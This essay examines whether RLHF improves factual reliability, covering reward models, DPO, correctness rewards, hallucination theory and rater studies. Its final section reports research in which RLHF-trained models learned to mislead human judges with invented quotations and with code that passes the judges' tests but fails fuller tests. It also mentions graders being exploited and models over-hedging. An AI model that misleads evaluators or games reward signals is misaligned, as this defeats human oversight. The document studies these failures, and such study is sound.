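# The limits of RLHF for factual reliability: rare facts, long documents and questions across domains

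## What preference tuning changes, and the kinds of factual error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on summarising text. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Part of its appeal is that most people can pick the better of two answers, such as two replies to a worried friend, even if they couldn't define a good one in advance.

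Preference training is less suited to facts than to tone, because a rater can prefer a false answer without noticing the error. Whether preference training makes a model more reliable about facts depends on what each stage of training can change.

### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model processes a very large body of text, and its parameters shift to give more probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. Most of what the model stores about the world comes from this stage. The result is a base model, which continues text but isn't trained to answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush and then runs on into the governor of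 Florida, an executive order and a note about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant made by further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models give the right name, and the further training changed the text that follows it.

The standard recipe for that later training comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. The first step is supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good answers, and trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with such answers. The objective was still to predict the next word, but every example was now a request followed by a useful reply.

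The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but reversed that order for its final evaluations. Whatever the instructions, Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the others shown, and sometimes all of them are wrong.

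A reward model turns these choices into a score. It is a language model whose output layer gives a single number for a whole answer, and developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical account of paired comparisons:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split between raters. If A leads by one point, it predicts that 73% will choose A, and if A leads by two points, 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer would not change any prediction. The scale therefore has no zero point that separates true answers from false ones. A pair of wrong answers trains the reward model in the same way as a pair with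 one right answer.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model generates answers to a further set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × drift from the starting model

The drift term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they were before this step. Lambert describes β as the control on that distance. A larger value keeps the model closer to its starting point, which leaves the optimiser less freedom to increase reward. Some restraint is necessary because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those the raters saw. Among very different answers, the optimiser can find text that scores well but that nobody would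 like.

The reward is normally a single score for the whole answer. One wrong date in a four-paragraph biography lowers that score only to the extent that the raters' choices trained the reward model to penalize wrong dates.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or fresh answers during training. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) took the known formula for the best tuned model under a given reward and drift penalty, and rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the model's probabilities relative to those of its starting point. That reward can go straight into the Bradley-Terry formula, so DPO can train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with larger adjustments for pairs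 that the model currently has in the wrong order. People still supply the same kind of comparisons, and the term preference tuning covers both methods.

### Rewards for being right

Training with a correctness reward uses the same objective as RLHF but replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer. An answer that passes the check earns a fixed positive reward, and any other answer earns zero. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on the assistant mentioned above, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

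Developers have used such rewards mostly for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, but they also work for short factual questions. Suppose the question is when the Eiffel Tower opened. One response gives the wrong year, 1887, in a well-written paragraph about the World's Fair, and another gives only the correct year, 1889. A hurried rater may well choose the paragraph, but a program that compares each response with the reference answer would give it no reward. This method requires a correct answer in a form that a program can match, which nobody has for a two-page biography.

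Several methods lie between the two. Lambert describes preference pairs in which the chosen answer is correct and the rejected one is incorrect, so the data is formatted as a preference but the label records correctness. Developers can also train a model to predict whether an answer is right. Its training labels are "correct" or "incorrect", but its score is still a prediction and can be wrong. With rubric rewards, a grading model compares each answer with criteria written for that prompt. *PaperGym*, a 2026 paper on training models to write research plans, notes that the model being trained can exploit the grader's blind spots. For factual reliability, whether the label records somebody's preference or the answer's correctness matters more than the name of the algorithm.

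Current models are trained with a mixture of these methods. Lambert calls RLHF "just one piece of post-training", which covers everything done to a model after pretraining. The Tülu 3 recipe used supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, then preference tuning, then correctness rewards on roughly 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, relied mainly on correctness rewards and added preference reward models in its final stage. Recipes have since diverged further. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes developers who train separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and code, then train one general model to match the specialists' outputs.

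People often use "RLHF" loosely to mean all the training that turns a base model into a released assistant, which makes evidence about its effects harder to interpret. Comparing a released assistant with its base model measures the combined effect of every training stage. Isolating the effect of preference tuning requires an experiment that holds the other stages fixed.

### Five kinds of factual error

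A hallucination is a plausible false statement presented as fact, or a statement that contradicts text the user supplied. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) sorts hallucinations by what they conflict with. A factuality error conflicts with real-world facts, as when an answer credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. A faithfulness error conflicts with the user's instructions, the supplied text or another part of the answer. This distinction is useful for describing outputs, but causes matter more for judging a training method, because two identical wrong answers can need different repairs.

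Sometimes the model never encoded the fact, meaning that its parameters do not store it. For example, if the surname of a village school's first head teacher appears only in an unscanned parish register, any surname the model produces is a guess. The same can happen with a rare fact, also called a long-tail fact, that appeared in the training text too seldom for a model of that size to retain it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) call this condition "empty shelves" in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*.

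Calderon and colleagues use "lost keys" to mean facts that a model has encoded but does not recall when asked an ordinary question. For example, a model may correctly name the Boardwalk club when asked where the rock band Oasis played its first gig, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. To test for encoding, they give the model the source passage, cut off just before the fact, and have it either complete the sentence or answer a question with the passage as context. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either task are correct. To count as knowing the fact, the model must meet a stricter standard and answer four questions about it, in two wordings and in both directions. Both definitions rely on the model's behaviour, which is an imperfect guide to what it has encoded. A model might complete the passage by guessing well,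 or hold the fact in a form that the passage does not bring out.

A model can also give a wrong answer because it is unsure and answers anyway. Asked ten times for the birthday of a minor poet, it might give six different dates without mentioning any doubt. The spread shows that no single date has much probability. The model could instead abstain, by declining to answer or replying "I don't know". A related property is calibration, the agreement between a model's stated or implied confidence and how often it is right. Guessing overlaps with gaps in storage and recall, because a model that can't produce the right date may guess a wrong one instead of abstaining. Training it to abstain could therefore remove the false statement without filling the gap.

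When a prompt includes a document, the model can miss or contradict a fact stated in it. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the summary places it in the mountain ranges of central Africa. In a long document, the model must also find the right line. For example, a tenant might paste in a ninety-page lease and ask for the notice period, and the model might answer one month, which is common in leases, when clause 61 requires three. The model didn't need any information about that lease in its parameters to answer correctly. Its stored knowledge may even cause the error, if it gives the usual figure instead of the one in the lease.

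Finally, a model may fail to combine facts that it can state separately. It might correctly date Mozart's death to 1791 and the premiere of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony to 1824, yet still answer that Mozart could have heard the symphony. Questions across domains often require combining facts in this way. For example, whether a pilot may fly the morning after taking a sedating antihistamine depends on one fact from pharmacology and another from aviation rules, and relatively few texts discuss the two together. When a model gets such a question wrong, testers need to ask for each fact separately to tell a missing fact from a failure of reasoning.

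### The claim under test

Critics of RLHF often make the broad claim that preference tuning leaves rare facts, long documents and multi-domain questions unsolved, because a preference signal cannot repair gaps in a model's knowledge. A choice between two answers shows which one a rater liked, but does not supply the right answer if neither contains it. Rafailov and colleagues say such training is meant to select the desired behaviour from a model's wide knowledge and abilities. For example, they want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people share without asserting it in half of its replies, which is a choice among things the model already stores.

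A stronger version of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, named in *LIMA*, a 2023 paper on tuning with few examples. It holds that models acquire almost all their knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later tuning mainly teaches them which format to use. Lambert rejects it. When base models are trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, they learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of format. Lambert thinks the milder idea, that post-training draws out latent ability, probably holds only for light recipes and fails for the compute-heavy ones at the frontier. Lambert's objection is strong, but it applies only partly to facts, because a model that can work out the solution to an equation from what it already stores still can't work out the name in the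 parish register.

So the claim may be right about some errors and wrong about others. Calderon and colleagues argue that encoding failures call for changes to pretraining, such as larger models or wider data, whereas recall failures leave room for post-training to help. If a model never encoded a name, a rater's choice between two wrong guesses won't supply it, though a preferred answer that happens to contain the name could in principle teach it. Raters can reward abstention directly, provided they prefer an honest "I don't know" to a confident guess. A useful preference about the ninety-page lease depends on a rater who has found clause 61, and one about the pilot's question depends on a rater who can judge both the pharmacology and the aviation rules.

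## The theory of what a preference signal can teach

Preference tuning and correctness rewards both start from a model that already gives each possible answer some probability, and they change those probabilities. The training objective, average reward minus β times drift from the starting model, has an exact solution, so it is possible to calculate how much a given set of rewards would raise the probability of a correct answer that the model rarely produces.

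### The optimum and the odds rule

Take a single prompt. Let p₀(y) be the probability of answer y before tuning, p(y) its probability after tuning, and r(y) its reward. The quantity to maximise is

sum over y of p(y) × r(y) − β × sum over y of p(y) × log(p(y)/p₀(y))

and the probabilities p(y) must add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising answers, spells out the solution that Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. The derivative with respect to p(y) must therefore have the same value, c, for every answer:

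r(y) − β × (log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + 1) = c

Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective is strictly concave, so there is no other maximum. The result has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward in the place of evidence, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

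Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. It cancels, however, in the ratio of two answers:

p(A)/p(B) = p₀(A)/p₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Under the odds rule, if raters can't tell the right date from a wrong one, a reward model fitted to their choices gives both the same score, so the exponent is zero and tuning leaves the odds between the two dates unchanged. Tuning can still raise or lower the probability of both dates relative to "I don't know".

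The rule also shows how much effect a slight ability to spot errors has. Under the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r(A) − r(B)) equals the odds that a rater picks A over B, so tuning multiplies the model's starting odds of giving A rather than B by the rater's odds raised to the power 1/β. With β = 0.2, the exponent is 5. If raters pick the right answer 55% of the time, tuning multiplies its odds by 2.7, and if they pick it 60% of the time, by 7.6. If they pick it only 40% of the time, perhaps because the wrong answer reads better, tuning divides its odds by 7.6.

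These figures assume that the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly and that a single hidden score explains those choices. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* warns that the second assumption may not hold for real comparisons. Rare facts add another difficulty, because the prompts used during reinforcement learning are usually ones no rater has judged, and the reward model has to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones without a rater's label. If it doesn't encode a minor poet's birthday, it has no basis for scoring one date above another.

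### A worked example

Suppose β = 0.2 and a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.001, replies "I don't know" with probability 0.1, and gives one of many wrong answers with probability 0.899. The wrong answers all earn the same reward, so we can treat them as one group. One point of reward multiplies an answer's weight by exp(1/0.2), or about 148.

With a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else, the right answer's weight rises from 0.001 to 0.148. The other weights stay at 0.1 and 0.899. Dividing by the new total of 1.147 gives the right answer a probability of about 13%. The table compares this result with those for other rewards.

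| Rewards | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.1% | 10% | 89.9% |
| 1 for any specific answer, 0 for "I don't know" | 0.1% | 0.07% | 99.8% |
| 1 for right, 0 for anything else | 13% | 9% | 78% |
| 1 for right, 0 for "I don't know", −1 for wrong | 58% | 39% | 2% |
| 1, 0 and −1, but right answer starts at one in a billion | almost 0 | 94% | 6% |

Raters who like confident answers but can't check them produce the result in the second row, where abstention almost disappears and the right answer is no more likely relative to the wrong ones. A plain correctness reward does make the right answer more likely. *The Invisible Leash* (2025), a paper on such rewards, notes that the probability of every correct answer rises by the same factor, however the answer is worded. Here that factor is about 129. But "I don't know" and a wrong answer both earn zero, so the odds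 of the first against the second stay at about one to nine, and the model is still wrong 78% of the time. Taking a point away for wrong answers divides their weight by 148, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the fourth row.

When the right answer starts at one in a billion, multiplying its probability by 148 has no visible effect. The penalty still moves most of the probability to "I don't know", which makes the model far more reliable on this question, though it can't answer it. Raters could get the same result without knowing the answer by giving a point to "I don't know" and nothing to any specific answer. However, this scoring lowers the probability of right and wrong answers alike, so it would have cut a right answer that started at 0.1% to about 0.006%.

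### What the formula leaves out

An answer that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. A matching theorem in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) shows that an update of this form can raise the probability of a correct chain of reasoning only if that chain was already possible. The proof covers one idealised training step, not the behaviour of a real algorithm over many steps.

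Exact zeros are unusual, though, because language models commonly give every string some positive probability, as Kalai and Vempala (2024) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Developers also sometimes repeat the process starting from the tuned model, which can raise the odds by more than the factor of 148. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives that k such rounds have the same optimum as one round with β divided by k. Five rounds at β = 0.2 would multiply the right answer's odds by about 72 billion, so a right answer that began with a probability of one in a billion would end near 99%, even with the plain correctness reward.

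Real training wouldn't reach that point, because the algorithm learns only from answers the model generates. If it samples 16 answers to a question, an answer with probability 0.001 appears at least once about 1.6% of the time. An answer with probability one in a billion practically never appears, so its reward has no effect. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) therefore separately analyses how many reward checks and training steps are needed when the base model gives the correct response a non-trivial probability and when it does not.

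A dense reward, which gives credit for partial progress, can ease this problem. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) confirms that an answer's starting probability strongly affects how easily reinforcement learning can teach it, but finds that a sufficiently dense and correct reward can teach behaviour to which the base model gives almost no probability. For a birthday, such a reward might give some credit for the right month, so that the model first learns the month and then has only about 30 days to try. Few reward models could give this credit for an obscure date, since someone would have to know the date first.

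Preference tuning also tends to fall short of the optimum on its training comparisons. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports that most leading preference-tuned models of its time gave the preferred answer the higher likelihood in under 60% of pairs from common datasets. The paper attributes much of the gap to the DPO objective, which is poorly suited to correcting even mild ranking errors in the starting model.

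The formula's largest omission is generalisation. It treats each prompt separately, as if a model could change its probabilities for one question without affecting the others. In a real network, all questions share the same parameters, so training on one changes the answers to others. The 58% in the table is the optimum for a question whose answers earned those rewards, and the formula doesn't predict the answers to questions that were never in training. The effects between prompts can be large and odd. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* covers a case where even random rewards improved mathematics scores. This could happen when training stayed within a narrow domain and the model already gave the correct answers high probability. Random rewards over a broad mix of prompts degraded the model.

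### Why a base model guesses

The formula takes the starting probabilities as given, so it doesn't explain why a base model would give 90% of its probability to wrong answers even if all its training text were true.

Kalai and Vempala consider facts that follow no rule, such as who ate which sandwich at which café last Tuesday. A good predictor of text should give such sentences some probability, because people write them. But when a model generates one it hasn't read, the sentence will nearly always be false. They prove that a calibrated model must generate these falsehoods at a rate roughly equal to the fraction of such facts that appear exactly once in its training text.

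Their proof left out prompts and the option of abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, added both, using a link to a simpler task called Is-It-Valid. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones drawn from the training text and half of them plausible false ones picked at random. The task is to label each statement valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as the classifier: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. With V for the number of valid statements, the theorem is

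error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − V/E − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total that the training text gives to them.

The proof considers the classifier's two possible mistakes. A false statement above the threshold adds 1/(2E) to the classifier's error, but the model generates it with probability above 1/E, at least twice as much. For true statements below the threshold, the classifier's error is half the probability that the training text gives them. A calibrated model gives statements below the threshold about the same total probability as the training text does. At most V of those statements are true, each with probability at most 1/E, so true statements account for at most V/E of the total and the rest goes to false ones.

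For birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern in other people's birthdays helps to tell which is right. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many birthdays the model has never seen with a method due to Alan Turing. The share of items that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the probability that the next item will be new. A fact that appears once is called a singleton (Kalai and Vempala say "monofact"). If 20% of birthday facts in the training text are singletons, a base model should state a false birthday at least about 20% of the time. With a billion training examples, the theorem's corrections for sample size and for the limited number of wrong dates each subtract about half a percentage point, which leaves roughly 19%, minus δ.

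Adding plenty of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve this, because a calibrated model abstains only about as often as the text does. Obituaries, for example, give the date of birth, so a model that imitates them well will also give one.

The singleton rate is only a lower limit on how often models make errors. Most country capitals appear many times in training text, so the limit for them is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear many times, yet models have been notorious for fabricating them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. A model can therefore lack a rare fact even if its training text repeated it.

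### A test on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts repeat. They first used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the previous one. The facts came from the film database IMDb, and each listed an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose. The theorem subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, so it is compatible with a hallucination rate below the singleton rate.

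They then fine-tuned four small transformers, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on 10,000 made-up biographies. The models again hallucinated more when the training data had less repetition. They also deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating a small part of the training data many times. In one run on T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%. Accuracy on prompted questions held steady, though it would have kept improving slowly without the added repetition. On the GPT-2 models, repetition at the end of training increased hallucination, and repetition at the start reduced it by only 8 to 10%.

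The evidence for the direction of the relationship is good, but the size of the benefit from deliberate miscalibration depends heavily on the model. Miao and Kearns found that the coefficients varied between models and datasets, and they declined to treat the bound as an equation. The experiments support the account of where errors come from, but they involved no preference tuning, so they did not test how well feedback removes those errors.

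### Why errors after tuning are not inevitable

Kalai and Vempala write that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", and Kalai and colleagues say it is inevitable only for base models, although people often cite these theorems as proof that language models will always hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a system made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to anything else. It makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because δ is large, as "I don't know" is far more common in the system's output than in ordinary text.

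Calibration here means that a model's probabilities match how often statements occur in text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the work, that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". They mean calibration to text, so a tuned model could still judge its own chances of being right. For example, a model that answers when it is 90% sure and otherwise abstains would match its confidence to its accuracy very well while departing from the statistics of its training text. Kalai and Vempala cite GPT-4, whose calibration on a multiple-choice test worsened after reinforcement learning, as an example of tuning that trades calibration for fewer errors.

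However, poor calibration alone does not prevent hallucination. A model that gives the same wrong birthday every time is badly calibrated and still wrong. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a related result for the original setting, which has no prompts and treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. In that setting, any model that gives probability to statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. For arbitrary facts, tuning therefore has to move probability towards abstention or towards statements the model has read.

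### Scores that favour guessing

Tuning can teach models to abstain, but tuned models still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score them. Most benchmarks give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Under that rule abstaining is never the best choice, because even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by abstaining.

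The remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. A guess with probability q of being right has an expected score of

q − (1 − q) × L

which is above zero only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty should therefore be

L = t/(1 − t)

That gives a penalty of 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, and the journal version has 3.) The worked example's rewards of 1, 0 and −1 correspond to t = 0.5.

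Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question, which they call an open rubric. In 2026 they tested this on four models from 2025, with and without a simple check against hallucination in which the model generates two answers and abstains if they disagree. When the question didn't state the penalty, the check lowered GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA from 49% to 42%, but raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when one point was deducted for each error. When the question stated the penalty, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

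This shows that a plain accuracy score can make a useful safeguard look harmful. It doesn't show how closely developers follow such scores when they train and select models. Kalai and colleagues base that part of their argument on how common these benchmarks are. The same reasoning applies to training whenever developers use the same score as a reward, as in the third row of the table.

### What a ranking cannot convey

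A preference ranks two responses but doesn't specify how large the penalty for a wrong answer should be. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published guidance ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, without specifying the distances between them. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on a class of questions. Raters who check the facts will prefer its answer to "I don't know" 60% of the time, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, the model gains an average of 0.2 points per question by answering when the penalty is 1, but loses 3 when the penalty is 9. It should therefore answer in the first case and abstain in the second. A reward model that can't tell which answers are wrong will score answering above abstaining in both cases, because answering wins most comparisons.

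Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove a general theorem about this loss of information. They picture a pretrained model as a fixed set of circuits, each of which can produce an answer to any question. Post-training only changes which circuit handles which question. Their introductory example has a model that can't tell three questions apart and must use the same circuit for all of them. With numbers filled in, it looks like this:

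| Circuit | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Circuit C is the best choice overall, but it doesn't come first on any question. Standard RLHF is equivalent to a voting method called the Borda count, which here gives two points for first place and one for second. Circuit A gets four points and C gets three, so training selects A. The rankings don't show that C loses narrowly on the first two questions or that A fails completely on the third.

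The theorem covers every pretrained model and every training algorithm, provided that possible questions far outnumber the model's circuits and internal representations. There is always some goal for which training on rankings alone leads to a model worse than the best reachable one, by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of circuits. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) derives similar losses from disagreement among raters, but the result of Zhao and colleagues holds without such disagreement.

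This is a worst-case result, and there are ways around it. If raters' inconsistency followed the usual exponential form of the Bradley-Terry model, we could infer how strongly they preferred one answer from how often they disagreed, and earlier work proved that training could then find the optimum. Zhao and colleagues doubt that real inconsistency is so informative, and show that the problem returns under another version of the model. A small number of actual scores also helps. The number needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of circuits, and the scores could be as simple as flags on especially bad answers.

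For a short question where every response is either right or wrong, an informed rater's choices lose little information, because success has no degrees. The loss matters more for long answers that mix true and false claims, and for abstention, where the right threshold for answering depends on how harmful an error would be.

### Can a preference add a fact?

Preference training can teach a model a fact it did not encode, so the slogan "a preference cannot add a fact" is false as it stands. Suppose a birthday appears nowhere in the training text and the model spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates. The right date starts at 0.27%, and 16 samples will include it about 4% of the time, so training can find it. With a correctness reward and β = 0.2, the optimum for that question gives the right date a probability of about 29%. The new information comes from whoever supplied the answer key, and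 a rater with the obituary could supply it through comparisons. A surname would be much harder to teach, because with 100,000 equally likely candidates the same reward would raise the probability of the right one only to about 0.15%.

A preferred answer that happens to contain the missing fact can also teach it. This may be inefficient, since *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* cites evidence that methods like DPO tend to concentrate probability on responses that were already likely.

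The slogan therefore depends on the assumption that neither the answers nor the judge supplies the missing information. If no answer contains the fact, the judge can't select it, and if the judge can't recognise the fact, the odds rule leaves its odds unchanged. Theorems about fixed circuits can't remove the need for this assumption. Zhao and colleagues assume that post-training only redirects existing abilities, citing experiments that suggest this, so their result isn't independent evidence that post-training can't add new ones.

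The slogan also assumes that training on other questions doesn't help with a question the training data never answers. This is true for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, and the proof of the singleton bound in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) shows why. If the answer never appears in training, the model's output doesn't depend on what the answer is, so a person's birthday could just as well be chosen at random after training. The argument applies to any kind of training, including preference tuning. A model given feedback on a million other birthdays therefore still has a 1-in-365 chance of getting this one right.

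That independence fails if the answer appeared even once in the pretraining text. The model may then have encoded the date but be bad at producing it, and feedback on other questions could in principle improve its recall. Feedback on other birthdays can also teach a model to reply "I don't know" about one it has never seen, because that reply is appropriate whatever the date is.

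## What human raters and reward models favour

Under the odds rule, the effect of preference tuning on a fact depends on how often raters choose the right answer over a wrong one. Researchers have studied this directly, by comparing raters' judgements with more careful checks, and indirectly, by testing models before and after RLHF. Most of the detailed studies date from 2022 to 2024, so their error rates are for models that developers have since replaced.

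### Confident wording hides errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to look for ten kinds of error in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, much more than factual errors or contradictions of the supplied text did.

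Part of that low weight may come from errors that the crowdworkers missed. They agreed with each other less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also rated a text as less factual when the researchers showed it under the wrong prompt, although the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their view of the facts.

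In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers again looked for errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also carefully checked a sample of 300 texts themselves. The table gives the share of texts in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

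| Style of text | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' rate was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious texts, but less than a tenth of it for assertive texts. The researchers' sample covered five styles, with only about 60 texts in each. The difference between their rates of 20.3% and 24.6% is therefore two or three texts, which isn't good evidence that assertive texts contained more errors. The gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers is much larger, but the researchers knew their own hypothesis and acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased.

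Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings, at 0.68. Better answers may sound more assured, so this doesn't show that raters reward assertive wording for its own sake. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in other ways too.

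Raters can also push a model towards caution. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to reward "epistemic humility", and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is why the model hedged too much. It hedged even on the easy question of what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, replying that nobody could accurately predict the result and listing factors such as the cannonball's weight and density. To make a model cautious only where it lacks the answer, raters would have to reward doubt on questions the model tends to get wrong and penalise it on the others.

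### Learning to persuade

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem.

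The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the outputs. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and nobody knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

The models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and had first been trained on examples of the tasks. For reading, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments in this task, made without a time limit, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The researchers had too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the judges,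 who in a pilot study had usually relied on two or three simple tests.

| Training | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

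Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it missed. The judges also put in no less effort, since the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF.

Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which made its errors easy to spot. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one example, it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Programs written after RLHF were harder to read and better at passing the judges' own tests. One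 passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before RLHF for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its faults were easier to find.

Wen and colleagues also ran the reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness. With this reward, correctness improved, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the rewards based on human judgement. Since the training method was otherwise the same, this is good evidence that those rewards caused most of the problem.

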